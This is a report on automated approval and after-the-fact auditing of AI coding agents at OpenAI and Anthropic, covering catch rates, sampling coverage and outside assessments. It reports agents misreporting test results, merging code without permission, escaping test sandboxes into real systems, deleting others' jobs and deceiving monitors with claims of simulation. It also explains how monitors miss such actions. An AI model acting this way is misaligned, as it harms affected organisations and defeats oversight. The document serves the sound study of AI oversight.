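| Auto-review denied the action, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. The automated reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, but an approval rate is a poor measure of quality for any reviewer, human or automated. OpenAI also compared the reviewer's decisions with those of users, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, since people often approve prompts out of habit.

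OpenAI measured Auto-review's catch rate on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. When agents followed hostile instructions, it denied 99.3% of cases in three attack categories, but 90.2% when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the added cases because they weren't serious enough to block.

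The 90.3% doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, which caught about 83% of its 52 real cases. The two companies used different cases, and real overreach may be harder to recognise than synthetic examples. Anthropic's reviewer did better on synthetic cases than on real ones, catching 94.3% of the synthetic data leaks.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. In tests, people and AI systems found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make requests that look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for these risks, including of the agent's written reasoning.

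### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched auto mode as an option in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps on these plans. By late November, it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, including those for large companies. However, organisations with special settings for American health data still started in manual mode.

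In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's ordinary requests. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it. This is safer because a fault in the reviewer then stops the work instead of letting actions through unreviewed.

Some engineers and managers still personally approve certain actions that are hard to undo. The Nuro engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed checks the comments Claude writes on his colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages, and an engineer at the software company Gusto verifies every step that affects live systems. Anthropic selected the companies, so their experience may be better than average, but these exceptions are consistent with Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes.

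### Outside tests and criticism

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the design when it launched. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) argued that an AI model can't reliably protect against hostile instructions because its decisions aren't predictable. He preferred a sandbox that enforces fixed limits on files and network connections. In August, he accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He also wanted more independent evidence that it resists hostile instructions.

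Anthropic commissioned one such test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the reviewer to stop. The results for Codex are more informative about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

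In October, researchers at Singapore Management University ran a more independent test on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could do harm while carrying out a reasonable-looking request (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Shall We Approve?*). With auto mode's rules and procedure, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval, but the agent also completed fewer tasks safely (44.0% compared with 57.4%). The reviewing model came from OpenAI and the agent from another company, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent. The results are therefore better evidence about this method of review than about Anthropic's product.

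The method's main weakness is that the reviewer, like a person who sees only the raw command, can't tell what a project script will do when the command runs it. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, shows the reviewing model what changed, and only then keeps or reverses the changes.

With Caper, harm fell to 6.7% of the 682 tasks. The researchers also wrote 102 tasks in which a program did damage that its name didn't reveal, and paired each with a harmless version. When the same reviewing model had only the conversation and the command, harm occurred in 17.6% of the damaging tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With a report of the effects, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Reviewing this way took a median of about three seconds per decision and cost about two cents per task. But the approach works only when the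 system can contain and reverse the effects, so it can't try out a payment or an email.

### Does the reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

A Claude model usually reviews Claude's actions, and a GPT model reviews Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer helps because the agent is under pressure to finish its task, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. But the agent and reviewer may have learned the same mistaken idea of what is normal. Ghanem argues that a model may fail to flag the kinds of flaw it tends to produce, particularly when the reviewer and agent have similar training data or descend from the same model.

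Research on related tasks supports this concern. Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Buying the reviewer from another company solves only part of the problem. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by 12 models failed on the same tests far more often than independent programs would. Taking a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their failures had been independent. These studies concern writing programs and judging answers, so they don't show how often a reviewer of agent actions shares the agent's mistakes.

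An organisation could measure this with Ghanem's ratio, which divides the miss rate on the agent's own errors by the miss rate on seeded ones. In Anthropic's published figures, the reviewer missed 17% of real overreaching actions and 5.7% of synthetic leaks, which seems to give a ratio of about 3. However, the difference could come entirely from the kind of error, because most of the overreaching actions required a judgement about what the user had agreed to, while the leaks involved sending data out.

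A fairer test would have a Claude reviewer and a GPT reviewer judge the same set of harmful actions, proposed by both Claude and GPT agents, with the agents' names removed. If Claude's actions were harder to judge, both reviewers would miss more of them. If each reviewer missed more of its own family's actions, shared blind spots would be the more likely explanation. Ghanem recommends measuring each type of error separately and repeating the test whenever either model changes. The test would need far more than 52 real cases, and neither company has published such a result.

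A test in October 2026 found a different reason for an AI reviewer to miss errors. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the true values one line at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each look-up as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines would therefore save time only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

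Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every line and no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer look-ups per brief and made none in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of these final briefs. In another version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

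Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Every error that got through came from a review that had never looked at such a line, so shared blind spots don't explain these misses. The reviewer missed the errors because it relied on a false error rate of 3%, at which skipping the check was the right decision given the costs in its instructions. An AI reviewer doesn't need pay to stay vigilant, but it can still check less if it believes errors are rare.

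The experiment can't rule out shared blind spots in other work. The errors were planted, and Haiku made none of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo couldn't compare planted errors with natural ones. Looking up a number also leaves much less room for a shared misunderstanding than deciding whether a user has consented to a deletion.

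## Auditing AI actions after they have taken effect

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands. An organisation can still look for such actions afterwards in the records its agents leave. Such an asynchronous audit can cover millions of actions without slowing anyone's work, but it is useful only to the extent that people can still fix the problems it finds or learn from them.

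### From record to repair

AI companies usually call this offline monitoring when they apply it to their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary by a group that researches AI policy, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Software records what the agent read, wrote and did.
2. An AI model, called the monitor, reads the records and flags suspicious ones.
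3. A filter, often another model, discards flags that look like false alarms.
4. People read what remains and decide whether the agent did something harmful.
5. The organisation responds. It may undo the action, repair the damage, or change the system to prevent a repeat.

Accountants used automated auditing long before AI agents existed. A traditional audit examines a sample of transactions months after they take place. In a 1991 paper on continuous auditing, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system at AT&T's Bell Laboratories that kept comparing figures from a large computerised billing system with the values auditors expected, and raised an alarm when they differed. Auditors could then investigate while a problem was still small. A program can compare account figures directly, but much of an agent's record is text that has to be interpreted, so the AI companies use a model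 for the first reading.

Harmful actions can drop out at every step. Suppose the bank's agents take 25 harmful actions and 100,000 harmless ones in a week.

| Step | Harmful actions left | Harmless actions left |
|---|---|---|
| The agents act | 25 | 100,000 |
| The monitor receives 80% of the records | 20 | 80,000 |
| The monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones | 16 | 800 |
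| The filter keeps 75% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones | 12 | 40 |
| People confirm 75% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones | 9 | 2 |

The audit finds only 9 of the 25 harmful actions, or 36%, even though no step loses more than a quarter of those that reach it. That 36% is b in the earlier rule for choosing between prior review and a later audit. The bank could truthfully announce that its monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions it checks, and a customer might easily mistake that for the audit's overall catch rate.

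The filter screens out four harmful actions, but human review would hardly be practical without it. People would have to read 816 cases instead of 52, and 98% of the 816 would be false alarms.

Human reviewers can also mistake correct flags for false positives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on the tasks the company uses to train its models. Reviewers dismissed some of the correct flags, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. These checks covered training tasks rather than agents' actions, but a reviewer in an audit can make the same mistake.

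### What an audit can see that an approver cannot

An auditor can read the whole record of a session, whereas someone who approves one command at a time has to judge each one without knowing what the agent will do next. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In one, an agent had to update a program's tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the tests had been "converted" and added a green tick. Deleting an outdated test can be sensible, and the final message reads well, so the misreporting becomes visible only when someone compares the message with the deletion.

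Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and severe cases of evading oversight in about another 2%. Some agents merged code into the main program without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so other users may see different rates.

Comparing cases with each other also helps auditors find misuse, as well as the unequal treatment described earlier. An attacker can spread an attack over many requests that each look ordinary. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company report with the same title, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, Anthropic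 intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who had arranged for it to keep no data would lose some privacy.

Finally, auditors can search old records for problems they did not know to look for earlier. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Someone approving an action gets one chance to notice a problem, but an auditor can check again later, with a better model than existed when the agent acted, if the organisation kept the records.

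### How much a sample finds

Having a capable model read everything is expensive, so organisations often examine only a sample. An audit's coverage is the share of actions it examines. To see how coverage affects the chance of finding an incident, let s be the probability that the audit examines any given step, m the probability that the monitor detects a harmful step it examines, and k the number of harmful steps in the incident.

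The audit finds a particular harmful step with probability sm and misses it with probability 1 − sm. If the steps are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − sm)ᵏ, so

chance of finding the incident = 1 − (1 − sm)ᵏ

An audit that examines 0.2% of steps and detects every harmful step in that sample has an 18% chance of finding an incident with 100 harmful steps. The table gives the chance at other sampling rates under the same assumption of perfect detection.

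| Share of steps examined | 1 harmful step | 10 harmful steps | 100 harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 94.4% | Almost 100% |

Auditing a small sample of an agent's steps can reveal a habit that the agent repeats all day, but it gives almost no protection against a single disastrous action. If the audit samples 0.2% of steps, it has at least an even chance of finding an incident only if the incident includes about 350 or more harmful steps, and an agent can delete a database in one step.

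The formula depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent, which can fail in two ways. The first is if the organisation samples whole sessions instead of individual steps. If it picks 0.2% of sessions, it has at most a 0.2% chance of finding the incident, whether the agent took one harmful step or a hundred. Sampling 0.2% of individual steps would be 90 times more likely to find the hundred-step incident if the monitor recognised every harmful step it saw. But a step may look harmless without its context, and if the monitor recognised only 1% of harmful steps seen alone, the two methods would do equally well.

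The second concerns the monitor's mistakes. A monitor that misses one harmful step of an incident will probably miss the next for the same reason. Suppose it recognises every harmful step in half of all incidents and none in the other half. It then recognises 50% of harmful steps on average. For an incident with ten harmful steps, all of them examined, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of detecting the incident, but the real chance is 50%, and examining more steps cannot raise it.

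An organisation can get more from the same budget by examining risky kinds of action more often. The two companies whose figures are public have made different choices about this.

### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. The more severe cases went to people within 30 minutes.

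IT Brief UK reported that the system covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

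A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read carefully. Even if there were only ten million runs, that is no more than one alert per 10,000 runs. The rate could be low because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor misses much of their misbehavior, and the number of alerts alone is not enough to tell which.

The same difficulty applies to the absence of top-level alerts. If the monitor catches each case of scheming independently with probability q, the chance of no alert stays at or above 5% until about 3/q cases have occurred. That is about 30 cases if q is 10%, and about 300 if q is 1%. OpenAI had no confirmed real cases on which to measure q.

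The 99.9% also covers less than it might seem. METR, which assesses AI models and the companies that build them, later looked at the agents that OpenAI runs internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. It estimated that the monitoring system could cover roughly 75% to 94% of their traffic, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI's describes coding agents in March and METR's describes agents of all kinds that run on newer models. But taken alone, OpenAI's figure suggests that one action in 1,000 escaped the monitor, while METR's estimate implies at least one in 17 for the stronger models. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also says which agents it counted.

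### How Anthropic divides its attention

Anthropic publishes more detail about which actions it examines. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, and the security blog gives the sampling rates.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | The model's output | All |
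| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor in the first two rows reads only what the model wrote. It can detect an agent that reasons about deceiving someone, but it may be unable to determine whether the user asked for a deletion. The other monitor can compare the action with the request, and it eventually receives about half of the text that passes through agent software. A second stage removes false positives and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers.

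OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months also come to nearly 50 a week. The two companies count different things, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Or it may reflect how many cases a small team has time to read, in which case the number of human reviews would be a poor measure of how often agents cause harm.

The risk is that harm occurs where the company checks least. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%. On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations (pre-release tests of its models), especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. The company has since extended offline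 monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its strongest models, so the rates in the table predate this change.

### An agent that left no record

Auditors can't examine AI actions that nobody recorded. The security blog describes an incident from Anthropic's report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging this employee's use of AI nor covering it with automated monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs running on the computers.

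Anthropic learned of the incident because the jobs had disappeared. Without a log, the agent had gone unwatched, and the company cannot confirm its belief that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. Clearer instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat if the agent misunderstood, but it would be a much more serious problem if the agent knew the jobs belonged to other people.

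Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from running without permission checks. These controls act before an action takes effect, so they would help even when an employee's work isn't logged. According to the blog, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or every use of the sensitive computers.

Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody could notice the fault from an unusual pattern of flags.

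Here, however, the company had kept conversations to examine. According to the blog, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the retained transcripts and flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The rescan came too late to block a dangerous answer, but it gave the company some evidence about whether the eleven-month gap had done harm. The strength of that evidence depends on how many transcripts had been kept and how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 would miss.

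### The incident that the first search missed

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had found three incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search quickly through about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

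Staff found the missing records in August while gathering material to share with METR. The records contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The detection delay, the time between a harmful action and its discovery, was about seven months. Poor coverage rather than poor judgement seems to have caused the delay, since the first search had overlooked these records entirely.

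Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. Some press accounts could leave the impression that this larger search found the fourth incident, but by then the company already knew about it. The search had two stages:

1. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

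At five minutes per transcript, the second stage would have taken people about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The search is decent evidence that no similar break-in remained hidden, though weaker than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents, but the true catch rate could still be as low as 40%, using a 95% confidence interval. All four came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search, so a different sort of incident might have been harder to find. The search also looked only for harm involving the internet, so it is little evidence about whether an agent misused files inside the company.

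### Would the newer monitors have caught them?

Anthropic also ran its current safeguards on the three incidents it had found first. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The automated reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. The new offline monitors would also have caught two, but they missed the incident that worried the company most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed the package.

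The offline monitors read the agent's written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Reasoning can be very useful to an auditor because it may reveal what the agent intended, but the auditor needs to check its claims against other evidence, as a bank's auditor would compare a clerk's explanation with the account.

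The incident also shows the dependence between steps that the sampling formula leaves out. The agent made the same claim throughout a long run. A monitor that accepted the claim at one step would probably accept it at the others, so reading more of the record would not necessarily have helped.

These tests probably overstate how well the new safeguards work, because Anthropic built some of those safeguards after learning of the incidents. Auditing is also unlikely to get easier. The UK's AI Security Institute found in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)).

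### Detection is not the end of the delay

Even a fast audit can leave an agent time to do more damage. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after the review began. Almost 90% of the time between the behaviour and the stop passed during the review.

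An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take about 100 in the first 18 minutes and another 900 before the run ends. The company could reduce this number by automatically pausing an agent when the monitor raises a serious flag, then letting a person decide whether it may continue. A false alarm would cause some delay, but far less than requiring approval for every action.

Anthropic now has a classifier for its tests that looks for models aggressively probing or escaping the test environment, or unexpectedly gaining access to the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's audit of old records has thus led to more review before the commit point. A faster monitor could eventually allow OpenAI to check actions before they happen too, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

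Speed matters less when an audit is meant to improve the system. A pattern of overstated test results is worth discovering even a month late, because the company can still retrain the model or change its instructions. But delay adds to the harm when users have relied on those results or an agent has entered someone else's computers.

### Published figures do not show how much an audit catches

GovAI argues that outsiders cannot tell from the available information how effective either company's offline monitoring is overall. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, a form of seeded error that uses artificial records containing the kind of harm a badly behaved agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records but not how many reach a person, and later filters may discard some. In the bank's example, these two rates are 80% and 60%.

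OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported. This is encouraging, but employees may notice only the obvious cases. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, 30 of them obvious, and employees report 20 of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 30 obvious incidents and 10 of the others will have flagged every case that employees reported, but only 40% of all incidents.

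GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of their models' output they monitor, for each type of use;
2. report what share of synthetic attacks the whole system sends to people;
3. report what share of those attacks the people then escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real model might carry out.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough estimate of the share of attacks that the company would act on. For the bank, multiplying 80%, 60% and 75% gives the 36% that the audit really finds. This estimate assumes that attacks are as common in monitored traffic as elsewhere. The true share would be lower if an agent avoided monitored systems, and might be higher if the company monitored its riskiest work most closely.

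The fourth figure shows how much of the damage someone might still prevent, though the OpenAI case suggests that companies should also report how long they take to stop the agent. The fifth may be the hardest to get, because reviewers in several of the earlier experiments caught seeded errors more often than errors a model had made itself, and nobody can be sure what a real attack by a future model would look like.

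Publishing precise coverage figures could be risky, since a model that learned them might behave well only where it expected someone to look. But companies could give the most sensitive details to an outside assessor and publish the overall rates. Anthropic already withholds a description of specific weaknesses from the public version of its report. GovAI criticises these two companies, but it knew of no other frontier AI company that had published information about its offline monitoring.

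### METR's judgement of Anthropic

METR has seen more information than the public has. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

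METR based its view of the monitoring partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and these led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, someone who read only the published report would overestimate how much the audits catch. Readers also have to take part of METR's judgement on trust, because they can't see the examples.

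The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR did not test the monitoring for it. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review. METR also had some direct experience of the monitoring, because one of its staff had spent three weeks in February and March testing it from inside Anthropic. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

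Outside assessment of this kind is still voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each could have withdrawn without the public being told, and each could remove non-public information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It kept control of the final text, which it had not always had in earlier work for these companies. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill for access can still find real problems, as METR did, but its silence about a company would be weak evidence that the company's monitoring works.

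### Random checks in public services

Some government benefit programmes offer a useful comparison because they measure errors without waiting for a case to be flagged. In SNAP, the US food assistance programme discussed earlier, an audit after payment produces the error rates that will determine how much states pay towards the programme. State reviewers check whether a random sample of households received the right amount, and federal reviewers repeat part of their work. Reviewers also sample refusals and terminations, so they can find people whom the programme wrongly turned away.

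An AI company could also have people read a random selection of records, including those its monitor did not flag. This method suits benefit payments because they often contain errors. If one agent session in 10,000 contains serious harm, people who read 500 random sessions have about a 5% chance of seeing a case. For harm that rare, companies need to test their monitors with synthetic attacks, though random checks can still measure more common problems, such as agents overstating their success.

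Utah's prescription-renewal pilot had not reached the stage of monthly random checks in the latest published account, so it cannot yet show how many mistaken renewals those checks would find.
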